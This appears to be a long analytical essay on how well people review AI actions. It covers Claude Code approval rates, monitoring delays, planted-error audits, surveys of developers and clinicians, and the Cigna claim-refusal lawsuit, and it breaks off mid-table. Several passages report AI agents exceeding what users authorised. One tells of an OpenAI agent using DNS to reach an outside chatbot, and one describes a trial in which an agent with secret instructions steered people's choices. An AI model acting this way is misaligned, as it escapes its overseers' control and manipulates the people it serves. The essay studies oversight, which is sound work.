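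An earlier article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported an approval rate of 93%. The increase could mean that users were paying less attention, the agent was making safer requests, or different people were using it.

### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of requests, and a reviewer who never reads them approves 100%. The table shows four hypothetical reviewers who each receive 100,000 requests, of which 100 are dangerous.

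| Reviewer | Dangerous requests refused | Safe requests refused | Approval rate | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses 3% at random | 3 | 2,997 | 97% | 3% |
| Refuses every dangerous request and many safe ones | 100 | 2,900 | 97% | 100% |

The last two reviewers have the same approval rate as Claude Code's users, but one stops every dangerous request and the other stops almost none. A company can't tell them apart without knowing which requests were dangerous. Anthropic's experiment used a command known to be dangerous, and most of the 1,053 testers approved it, so it is much better evidence of inattention than the 97% approval rate.

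Override accuracy also looks bad when errors are rare. When Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode, its automated check on commands, it blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of a set of real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user had authorised. If those rates applied to the 100,000 requests in the example, the check would stop 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 safe ones. Its override accuracy would be only 17%, even though it caught most of the dangerous requests and blocked few safe ones. An organisation that judged human reviewers by override accuracy alone could dismiss someone who performed this well.

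The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the set contained only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any that nobody noticed. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action, and that it can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

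### Approving less and interrupting more

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions than new users but interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. New users interrupted about 5% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), and more experienced users interrupted about 9%.

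Anthropic interprets this as experienced users moving from approving to monitoring. New users approve each step in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, they would probably have interrupted less.

But only some of the interruptions look like monitoring. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

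Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. The study's figures on experience cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Because the study reports automatic approval and interruption separately, the people who interrupted most may not be the ones who had stopped approving each action.

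Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less help. Interruption rates, like approval rates, depend on the agent and the work as well as on how closely people are watching.

A company could test the monitoring explanation by planting a mistake partway through a session and timing how long the user takes to interrupt. Half of Claude Code's turns last less than about 45 seconds, so users often won't interrupt in time. A late interruption matters less in software than in many other fields, because developers can usually test code before releasing it. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.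 It expects the move to monitoring to be slower, or to take another form, in fields where checking the output requires as much expertise as producing it.

From these findings, Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the agents that such rules would slow down. The high approval rates make the argument plausible for routine, reversible actions, but they don't support it for a refusal of medical treatment.

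### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

The sessions were from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. An AI model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe the harm was and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, 0 meant a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company. The published percentages are for harm of 7 or more, but manual approval did worse at every severity level Anthropic tested.

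Because these are percentages of flagged sessions, they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. This could happen if, for example, the system also flagged sessions for commands that auto mode had already blocked. Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flagged each kind of session.

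It also doesn't report how many sessions were graded. With 100 of each kind, the difference would be about six sessions against two, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 of each, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

Auto mode was optional at the time, so its users may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result. The comparison understates auto mode's advantage if auto mode users gave the agent longer and more ambitious tasks, which create more opportunity for harm, and overstates it if they were better at giving instructions.

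The grading could favour auto mode. In Anthropic's earlier tests, when auto mode let a dangerous action through, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. The grading model made a similar judgement when it scored how explicitly the user had asked, so it could have made the same mistake and missed some of the harm that auto mode let through.

It is also unclear how much of the harm in the manual sessions came from poor reviewing. Many users had rules that let commands run without a prompt, so some may never have seen the harmful command. The comparison is some evidence that auto mode prevents harm in real use, but the experiment is stronger evidence because its testers and the automated check judged the same commands.

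### From a warning to a decision

In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an outside chatbot. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and someone stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

The case spent only three minutes in the queue, so a shortage of reviewers can't explain the delay. Nearly 90% of the time passed after the review began. The reviewer may have spent that time establishing whether the warning was right, finding someone with the authority to stop the run, or worrying about the consequences of stopping it unnecessarily. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for its customers, says that a flag shows only that someone should review the agent's actions and doesn't establish that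 the agent disobeyed. It would help to have timestamps for when the reviewer concluded that the run should stop and when they asked for it to be stopped.

A company's account of a single incident is weak evidence of its usual speed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* infers from OpenAI's report on another incident that staff should either dismiss a false alarm quickly or pause the agent within 30 minutes. Anthropic says its human reviews almost always happen within a week of the agent's activity.

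Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week. AI systems filter and summarise them, and people then review about 50. An average review time covers only the cases that reach people, so a company could appear to respond quickly because its filter passes on very little.

According to the same paper, if an incident produced 5,000 flags and people continued to review 50 a week, clearing them could take years. It would take 100 weeks, assuming that the filter passed on all 5,000 and that reviewers could manage no more than 50 a week. They could probably work faster in an emergency, as the paper notes, and a company could find out how much faster by running a drill.

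### Agents waiting for people

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* also quotes Anthropic as reporting that "Claude sessions amount to around 80% idly waiting for human input". The figure comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study of the company's workforce by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026).

Press accounts report Anthropic's 80% figure in different ways. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean software forum, says that about 80% of the time in interactive sessions was spent waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, says that waiting for people caused 80% of session delays. These claims are very different. If an agent works for 50 minutes of an hour, waits eight minutes for a person and waits two for a slow computer, waiting for people accounts for 80% of its delays but only 13% of its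 time. The Korean summary is closer to the sentence quoted from Anthropic.

It is unclear from that sentence whether nights count, which could change what the figure means. Suppose an agent works for 4.8 hours of an eight-hour day and its session stays open until the next morning. It is idle for 40% of the working day but 80% of the full 24 hours. Some overnight idle time is deliberate. Nuro, an Anthropic customer, runs agents overnight so that finished code is ready for review in the morning. If an agent finishes at 2 a.m. and an engineer arrives on time at 9 a.m., the code waits seven hours for review.

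Much of the waiting probably isn't for approvals either. In Anthropic's earlier study of Claude Code, 11% of the agent's stops were to get approval or confirmation, compared with 35% to offer a choice between approaches and 21% to gather test results and other diagnostic information. Those figures are shares of stops rather than of waiting time, and they cover the product's users in general, so they can't be used to divide up the 80%.

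Overload is a likely reason for much of the waiting. Wilmers and colleagues report that by August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were running for six hours for every hour an employee worked. If those six hours exclude waiting, and sessions are idle 80% of the time, then about 30 hours of sessions are open for each hour of human work, too many for anyone to answer promptly.

The agents' requests are also hard to prioritise. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an engineer who compared the agents to children who sound equally urgent whether they need a juice box opened or have a bleeding finger. An engineer therefore has to open every request to sort the queue, which takes up some of the time that sorting would save.

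Hochstein also points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so someone who runs ten agents may sensibly leave most of them waiting. A company that pressed employees to answer faster could get quicker approvals but worse decisions. The figure matters more when a customer or a patient is waiting for the result.

### Reviewing AI-written code

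The waiting also reflects how much there is to read. The Anthropic study estimated how long employees would need to read everything that their agents write in a week, at 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results:

| Department | Hours to read one week's output |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

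An engineer who spent a 40-hour week only reading would get through less than a tenth of the output. This is a calculation, and actual review times could be much shorter, because an agent may write thousands of words on the way to a ten-line change and the reviewer may need only the ten lines. They could also be much longer, because most people can't check code as fast as they read prose.

Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews. Auto mode saves developers from approving individual commands, but it can lengthen the queue for review. In the earlier model of a single reviewer who can check ten items an hour, the average delay is 24 minutes when 7.5 items arrive an hour and 96 minutes when arrivals rise by 25%. Real teams can share the work, and the customers who adopted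 auto mode may have been growing faster anyway.

Reviewers with too much code to read may approve it after a glance, which should let more faulty code through. But *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* reports that the Anthropic study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that people deleted or reversed AI-written code no more often than human-written code. One limitation acknowledged in the study is that engineers didn't adopt agents at random times. People also reverse a change only after noticing a problem, so code with a security flaw that every reviewer missed would count as a success.

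### Audits with planted errors

US regulators already require tests with planted errors in other fields, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* points out. At airports, the Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto X-ray screens while staff check real bags. Clinical laboratories must process samples with known results alongside those of real patients, without being told the results, or face sanctions.

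The airport test is harder to prepare for than the laboratory one, because screeners know that false weapons sometimes appear but not which bag will contain one. The laboratory rule keeps the answer secret, but staff who recognise a test sample could take more care over it than over a patient's.

A company that wanted to audit its invoice reviewers could do it like this:

1. Collect real errors from refunds, complaints and second reviews, and create new ones of similar kinds and difficulty.
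2. Insert them at random times, including busy ones, and set the payment system to block them even if a reviewer approves them.
3. Record each decision and how long it took.
4. Count the planted errors that reviewers caught, and also the correct invoices they refused.

The audit needs a fairly large number of errors. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 83%. If a department catches 30 out of 50, the range is 46% to 72%. Most companies could therefore learn something useful about a department long before they had enough data to rank its reviewers fairly.

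Planted errors can also make reviewers more careful. In the earlier invoice example with a 0.5% error rate, a check was worth $1.75 to the reviewer but took $15 worth of time. If the company planted errors in another 4% of invoices, and blamed reviewers just as much for missing them, a check would be worth $15.75, so the reviewer would have a reason to make it. This incentive lasts only while the company keeps planting errors. An announced one-week audit would measure only how careful reviewers were that week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* cautions that such tests probably overstate how many errors people catch, because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

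Apollo Research, the AI safety company that published that paper, has tested auto mode in much the same way. Anthropic describes a two-week pilot in which Apollo inserted artificial attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the check. Apollo then retested it on attacks it had kept secret. On the secret set, the check caught about half of the attacks it had missed before, but missed about 2% of those it had caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

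Results on the secret set show that the check improved against new attacks as well as the ones Anthropic had seen. A company that trains its reviewers with examples of past errors could hold some back to test whether the reviewers also catch errors they haven't seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find weaknesses, so the 7% figure doesn't apply to ordinary use.

### Apollo's proposals for AI companies

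Apollo found no comparable public test of the people who review what these automated monitors flag. In November 2026 it proposed that the US government develop a reporting standard for leading AI companies. Three of the measures in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* concern human reviewers:

- The share of planted flaws, such as a code change containing a hidden backdoor, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers.
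- The total time from an agent's action to a monitor's flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix.
- The share of flawed AI proposals that people override, when someone has planted them among decisions the company reserves for humans.

As worded, the first measure could leave out flaws that monitors flag but reviewers dismiss. Suppose a company plants 100 flaws. The monitors flag 80, but reviewers dismiss 30 of those as false alarms. The reviewers also find 5 of the 20 that the monitors missed. The company could report a miss rate of 15%, because only 15 flaws went unnoticed by both the monitors and the reviewers, even though 45 would have taken effect. Apollo says the measure should account for human failures, and a standard could ensure this by counting every flaw that nobody stopped.

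The second measure would have shown that most of the delay in the OpenAI incident came after the review began. Apollo also wants governments to treat a sudden increase as a warning that reviewers can't keep up. A company could shorten the average by flagging fewer actions or by letting AI agents settle the flags themselves. Apollo therefore suggests reporting separately the flags that agents resolve without human review.

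The third measure is a catch rate, so the company would also have to report how many sound proposals people rejected. A larger difficulty is that a company may make only a few of these decisions a year, such as whether to begin a large training run or release a model. With two planted proposals, the score could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and senior staff might well recognise a strange proposal as a test.

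Apollo supports this measure with a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour. The paper doesn't report how often people chose the same option without the agent's influence, so the agent's effect is unclear. Apollo also runs such tests for AI companies, so it has an interest in a standard that requires more testing. The proposals are still useful to ordinary organisations, which make many more decisions and could plant enough errors to get a meaningful result.

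### How targets distort the figures

Each measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number itself.

| Measure | How it could improve without better reviewing | What to report alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Reviewers learn to recognise planted errors, or refuse almost everything | Correct recommendations refused, and results on unfamiliar errors |
| Override accuracy | Reviewers override only the most obvious errors | Catch rate |
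| Queue time | Reviewers open every case immediately and leave it | Time from opening a case to deciding it |
| Checking time | Reviewers leave files open to look careful, or hurry to look efficient | Planted errors caught in short and long checks |
| Approval delay | Reviewers approve doubtful cases just before the deadline, or send them back to restart the clock | Age of each case since the first request |

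Penalties can change reviewers' decisions as well as the recorded figures. If a company punishes reviewers for missing planted errors but not for refusing good invoices, reviewers will refuse invoices on weaker evidence. They will catch a larger share of the planted errors, but suppliers will wait longer for money they are owed.

Another problem with override accuracy is that someone must decide which overrides were right. The reviewer's manager isn't an ideal judge, since they may know what the reviewer decided and have a stake in the answer. A second reviewer could instead judge a random mix of approved and overridden cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. This is expensive, but it can also reveal wrong approvals, which a review of overrides alone would miss.

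Timestamps are easier to collect, since the system can record most of them automatically. They show when the recommendation appeared, when someone first opened it, asked for information, received it, passed the case on and decided, and when the decision took effect. Someone may open a file without reading it, so these times are most useful together with planted errors.

Waiting time also has to be measured from the first request. Suppose a company reviewing requests in Medicare's WISeR trial refuses an incomplete file on the third day and approves the complete one three days after it arrives. The company has met both three-day deadlines, but the patient has waited six days plus the time the doctor took to find the missing document.

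## How reviewers explain their decisions in interviews and surveys

Interviews and surveys can uncover reasons, habits and pressure from managers that don't appear in system records. For example, records can show that a reviewer left a case open for three days, but not that the reviewer was afraid to sign it. Interviews and surveys can't measure what share of errors reviewers catch, because reviewers don't know which ones they missed. They are also weak evidence about causes, because people may misjudge their own motives or prefer not to admit them.

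### Where developers draw the line

In *You Shall Not Pass!*, Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) asked software developers at Microsoft how much of their work they would let AI do. They emailed 8,000 developers and received 1,193 replies. They discarded unusable replies, including 412 whose written answers had too little detail to classify, and analysed the remaining 448.

Developers rated each of their tasks on how accountable they felt for the result, how much they identified with the work, how demanding it was and how much it mattered. They also described in their own words where they wanted AI and where they didn't. Three AI models sorted these descriptions, which covered 1,535 combinations of developer and task, into five levels, and two researchers checked a sample:

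1. AI has no role.
2. AI makes suggestions, and the developer does the work.
3. AI does the work, but it takes effect only after the developer approves it.
4. AI decides and acts, and the developer can veto the result.
5. AI decides and acts with little or no human involvement.

The median answer was level 3, in which a person reviews and approves the AI's work. About 74% of answers were at level 3 or below. Developers were most willing to hand over testing and security scans, and least willing to hand over work such as mentoring.

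The study examined separately what predicted letting AI do the work (level 2 to 3) and what predicted letting it go ahead without required approval (level 3 to 4). In the table, a number below 1 means developers were less likely to take that step when they rated a task higher. The ranges show how uncertain each estimate is.

| Developer's view of the task | Letting AI do the work | Letting AI act without required approval |
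|---|---|---|
| More accountable for the result | 0.82 (0.70–0.98) | 0.91 (0.76–1.09) |
| Identifies more with the work | 0.89 (0.74–1.07) | 0.78 (0.64–0.95) |
| More demanding | 0.97 (0.83–1.14) | 1.20 (1.05–1.42) |

These are odds ratios, and the associations are modest. If a developer had a 70% chance of letting AI do an ordinary task, the chance would be about 66% for a task where they felt one standard deviation more accountable.

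Accountability may matter at the earlier step because developers then start to answer for work they didn't do. A developer who approves AI-written code has only the review to show them what is in it, unlike one who wrote the code with the help of suggestions. One participant, who wanted AI only to make suggestions in code review, said that approving a change "puts my name on it".

Once developers have accepted that AI will do the work, they still have to decide who makes the final judgement. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that people who see a task as central to their profession will give up producing the work before they give up judging it. Developers are more willing to give up judging when a task is demanding, perhaps because checking takes effort they would rather save when tired. One participant loved coding but said there was "simply too much work" to keep doing it personally.

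The contrast between the two steps is less certain than this explanation suggests. The estimates for accountability, 0.82 and 0.91, are close and their ranges overlap, so accountability may matter about equally at both steps. Accountability also didn't predict the overall level of autonomy that developers accepted. Because all the data came from one survey, a developer who dislikes AI might have emphasised accountability as a respectable reason for refusing it.

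If the association is real, accountable people would rather do a task themselves than approve an AI's version of it. When a company makes them reviewers anyway, they may redo much of the work before signing. The records would then show long checking times, but it would be hard to tell whether care or fear of blame was the cause, because reviewers would be checking carefully out of fear.

Interviews at a large Danish software company suggest that reviewing AI's work can be a strain even for people who like the tools. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, spoke to 21 people a year after the company began promoting AI. Few opposed AI, but many found it stressful to answer for work they hadn't produced, which Alami and colleagues call "accountability anxiety". Checking was tiring partly because they had to understand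 the AI's output well enough to vouch for it. Unclear rules about AI and pressure to use it made the strain worse. Unclear authority and fear of blame may occur together, although interviews at one company can't show how much clearer rules would help.

### Wanting the final say

People who insist on approving an AI's work don't necessarily review it closely. In most of their answers, the Microsoft developers wanted at least a right of approval, yet Claude Code's users approve more than 90% of permission prompts. Both findings can be true because they come from different groups, and the Microsoft developers were describing whole tasks over the next few years, not single commands. Someone can also value the right to refuse but rarely need to use it.

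Evidence of a gap between stated preferences and behaviour is better when both come from the same people. In Yan's experiment, people who set rules for an AI agent usually told it to ask them first, but then approved most of the unrequested actions it asked about. To find out whether its cautious reviewers are also effective, a company could survey its reviewers and compare their answers with the number of planted errors they catch.

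### Defending decisions made by AI

Some employees have to justify an AI's decision without being able to change it. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026) reports that these employees rarely passed on the AI's output unchanged. The underlying study, *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025), followed three organisations in which AI had taken over decisions experts used to make.

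| | German bank | Seed company | Consumer goods company |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides | Who gets a loan | Which seeds are good enough | Which applicants get an interview |
| Who explains the decision | Loan officers, to customers | Seed sorters, to supply chain managers | Recruiters, to senior managers |
| Interviews | 70 | 23 | 46 |
| Days of observation | About 31 | About 170 | About 180 |
| What staff did at first | Hid the AI's reasons | Hid the AI's reasons | Displayed the AI's scores |
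| What they did later | Continued to hide them | Learned to interpret the AI's images | Redesigned the AI's reports |

(The paper's text gives 46 interviews for the consumer goods company, but one of its tables lists 56 people.)

At the bank, loan officers entered a customer's details and clicked a button. If the AI refused the loan, it listed brief reasons, which sometimes made no sense to the officers. One officer described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the AI had classified as financially unstable. Officers kept the screen turned away from customers and made up more familiar reasons, such as a new income threshold caused by inflation. One customer, who knew of no outstanding debts, replied "Mhm, okay, weird" when an officer told them the problem was a poor credit history.

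The seed sorters also invented reasons at first, blaming a seed's colour even when they didn't know why the machine had rejected it. Supply chain managers complained that "colour" didn't help them decide which country to send each batch to. The sorters then studied the machine's images, compared them with how the seeds grew, and began to explain the results at weekly meetings. Managers came to rely on these explanations when buyers complained.

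The recruiters are an exception to Harvard Business Review's summary, because they at first showed managers the AI's personality scores with little interpretation. Managers had often dismissed the recruiters' own opinions, and the scores seemed more objective. When managers asked whether a score of 59 was good or bad, the recruiters spent four months working with developers on a clearer report. They chose which employees to compare applicants with and wrote the descriptions, but presented the result as the AI's work.

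Mayer and colleagues attribute these differences to whether clients valued the experts' knowledge and whether the two sides met often enough for the experts to learn what clients needed. This is plausible, but three cases can't rule out other causes. One possible cause is feedback, since the seed sorters could find out how their seeds grew, whereas a loan officer never learns whether a refused customer would have repaid. The study describes whether clients accepted the explanations but doesn't assess whether the AI's decisions were right.

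These employees weren't reviewers, since they had nothing to approve, but their behaviour suggests that written reasons can be a misleading way to judge a review. A loan officer's note about an income threshold would look like evidence of judgement, although the officer had made none and the threshold might not exist. The researchers learned this by watching people work and gaining their trust, and it would be hard to learn from a form.

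The loan officers mainly feared seeming unnecessary. One worried about "rationalizing myself out of the equation" by admitting how much the AI did. This fear could also slow approvals, though it isn't among the usual explanations for delays. A reviewer who wants to look useful might edit a sound recommendation or ask for another document, which would look like careful checking in the records.

Some employees are formally allowed to override an AI but feel that they shouldn't. *From Tool to Agent* reports interviews with five people whose work involved AI scheduling, hiring or planning systems. It describes recommendations that became the expected course of action, sometimes only because of workplace norms or colleagues' expectations. A log would show that these employees were free to refuse, so an organisation could learn about the pressure only by asking them.

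### Clinicians who expect the blame

Doctors often say that AI gives them another way to be blamed. For *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, Stroud, Curtis and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 psychiatrists and 21 family doctors at one US health system in early 2022. The interviewers told the doctors about hypothetical AI tools, including one that identified patients at risk of suicide.

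One psychiatrist said that if a colleague trusted the machine and the patient died, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. A family doctor worried about the opposite case, in which the tool flags a patient, the doctor talks to them and decides they aren't in immediate danger, and the patient then dies. This worry has some basis, since mock jurors were harsher on radiologists who missed something an AI had flagged.

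By the earlier arithmetic, a doctor who fears blame for both following and overriding the AI has a reason to wait or to ask someone else to decide. But Stroud and colleagues asked about imagined cases, so they can't show whether doctors would do this in practice. The doctors were also generally optimistic about AI. One already found it useful to tell reluctant patients that the computer was worried about them, much as the recruiters used AI scores to persuade managers.

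Doctors in these interviews usually knew who makes the decision, but not who would be liable for a mistake. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* (Nouis, Uren and Jariwala, 2025), a British study, most participants agreed that clinicians should be ultimately responsible for patients. But a doctor who signs treatment orders asked how much of the blame for wrong AI advice should fall on the AI's developers. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* (2026), a psychiatrist said that the lack of an answer in Jordanian law made every decision with AI "feel like standing on sand". These doctors want clearer rules on liability. Clarifying their authority wouldn't solve the problem, because it is already clear.

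Some professionals would accept AI more readily if someone else took on the liability. Yu and colleagues interviewed 16 people in medicine, law, journalism and the public sector about why professionals do or don't use AI. One interviewee asked whether algorithms should carry malpractice insurance as doctors do, and objected to taking instructions from a system that left the doctor liable. Some companies that sell AI to law firms promise to cover losses from its mistakes. This protects the firm's money more than the lawyer's reputation, and the lawyer remains responsible to the client.

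The interviews also suggest that people in different professions fear different penalties. A legal interviewee said that judges might avoid AI because a wrong decision could become a "political liability" if they later ran for office. Journalists who use AI for research may risk only a mild reprimand. But the study included just two people from law, and some participants were researchers who had worked closely with professionals, not professionals themselves. The questions were also about why people choose to consult AI, not why they approve or reject a recommendation they already have.

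In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI* (2025), 3 of 20 British health professionals worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI's recommendation, while 2 others thought that AI could protect them by documenting the reasons for a treatment. The share of clinicians who worry about legal consequences may be higher than 15%, because people in an open-ended interview may not mention a concern unless someone asks.

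### Executives who use AI as protection

Some executives may welcome AI because it gives them something else to blame. *The Human Factor in AI-Based Decision-Making*, an older article in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study in which researchers gave 140 senior US executives the same scenario. An AI system recommended investing in a new technology, and the executives were asked how likely they were to invest and how much they would spend. Some would invest up to 18% more than others, depending on their usual decision-making style.

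Executives who normally put off decisions were happy to leave this decision to the AI. The article calls people who hand over most of a decision "delegators" and warns that they may treat the AI's advice as a "personal insurance policy". It doesn't say how many executives fit this description or whether anyone asked them about blame, so this motive is the researchers' interpretation. The executives also had no money of their own at stake.

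If the interpretation is right, executives and clinicians respond differently to similar fears, perhaps because different people judge their decisions. A patient's family can sue the clinician who signed, and their case is stronger if the clinician ignored an AI warning in the file. An executive whose investment fails usually answers to a board, which may be more forgiving if the analysis supported the investment.

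Fear can make approvals faster as well as slower. The article says that delegating to AI speeds up decisions and can break a deadlock, but may also encourage executives to take unjustified risks. Faster approvals after a company introduces AI don't necessarily mean that its managers have become more confident.

### Surveys about slow decisions

Large business surveys provide little evidence about why approvals are slow. For its 2026 report on workplace trends, Deloitte worked with the research firm Oxford Economics to survey more than 9,000 business and human resources leaders in 89 countries, and 60% of executives said they regularly used AI to support their decisions. Deloitte also claims that organisations are unclear about decision rights, but it bases this on its own research from 2022 and gives no figure for how many organisations have the problem. It sells advice on how to organise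 companies, so it benefits if readers think their organisations have this problem.

The Oracle survey that Deloitte cites comes closer to asking about delay. In it, 72% of business leaders said data had stopped them from making a decision. But the figure combines having too much data with not trusting it, so it doesn't show how common each problem was. More staff might help leaders who have too much to read, but those who doubt the data need better evidence. The question was also about data in general, not AI recommendations.

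An organisation could learn more by asking its reviewers about a particular case. For example, it could ask what they were waiting for on each day of the last approval that took them more than three days, then compare their answers with the system's timestamps. If a reviewer says they were waiting for a delivery note that arrived on the first morning, something else kept the case open after that. The organisation should also ask reviewers why their colleagues delay decisions, because the German managers in the survey by Artinger et al. noticed fear in others more readily than in themselves.

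## Court cases and rules on what counts as a real review

When a decision goes to court, someone has to establish whether the person who signed it had reviewed it. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over records that it would never give a researcher. But lawsuits are slow, and much of the public information about the leading case, against the US health insurer Cigna, is still allegation.

### How Cigna's doctors refused claims

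Cigna uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check bills for about 50 common tests and treatments. The patient's doctor submits one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis. If the procedure is on Cigna's list for that diagnosis, Cigna pays automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign a refusal on the grounds that the treatment wasn't medically necessary.

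In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, an investigation with The Capitol Forum. It reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that the doctors signed refusals in batches without seeing patient records, and one former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

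ProPublica attributes the average to internal company documents but doesn't show the calculation, so it is unclear what Cigna's system timed or whether the figure leaves out work that doctors did elsewhere.

The number of refusals gives a rough check on how long each review could have taken. A monthly spreadsheet that Cigna sent its medical directors showed that one of them had refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A doctor who did nothing else for 40 eight-hour days would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Two other doctors refused more than 80,000 and 63,000 claims, which would have left them at most about 14 and 18 seconds per claim. These limits don't depend on the 1.2-second figure, but they depend on the counts. Former Cigna doctors said the counts were total refusals, and Cigna didn't answer ProPublica's detailed questions about them.

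Batch approval made it cheaper to refuse a claim. Former executives said that an ordinary refusal, reviewed by a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, which is less than an ordinary review would have cost. This calculation also leaves out the effect on patients. When a careful check stops a wrong refusal, the insurer pays for both the doctor's time and the treatment.

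Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal against a PxDx refusal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. The case shows that PxDx could produce a wrong refusal that a second doctor didn't correct, but one case is little evidence of how often that happened.

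### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) said that the press had misrepresented a simple process for paying doctors faster. It said that PxDx happens after treatment, so it denies nobody care, and that patients who see in-network doctors shouldn't normally be billed for a refused claim. In an undated fact page, Cigna said that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx, and that its medical directors have no incentive to refuse the rest. The monthly spreadsheet counted cases rather than savings, so it doesn't directly contradict the claim about incentives. But a doctor who wants to clear PxDx cases quickly can do so by signing the refusals.

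The company also says that PxDx is "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", only software that matches codes. A fixed list of codes isn't AI in the usual sense, but it is harder to accept that PxDx isn't an algorithm, because computer scientists use that word for any step-by-step procedure, including matching codes. Cigna (2025) repeated the denial in its formal answer to the lawsuit, but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. The admission matters more than the label because the legal dispute is about who made that determination.

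Cigna's account of the doctors' work differs from that of its former employees. According to Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, the company said claims with mismatched codes go to a physician for individual review, no more than 50 at a time. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case, Cigna said doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a refusal. Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but didn't give another in its summary.

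### What the judge decided

Six patients sued Cigna in July 2023 and asked to represent everyone in the same position. Cigna asked the court to dismiss the case, but in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of it continue, in an *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*. At that stage a judge assumes the patients' allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

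| Claim | The patients' argument | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
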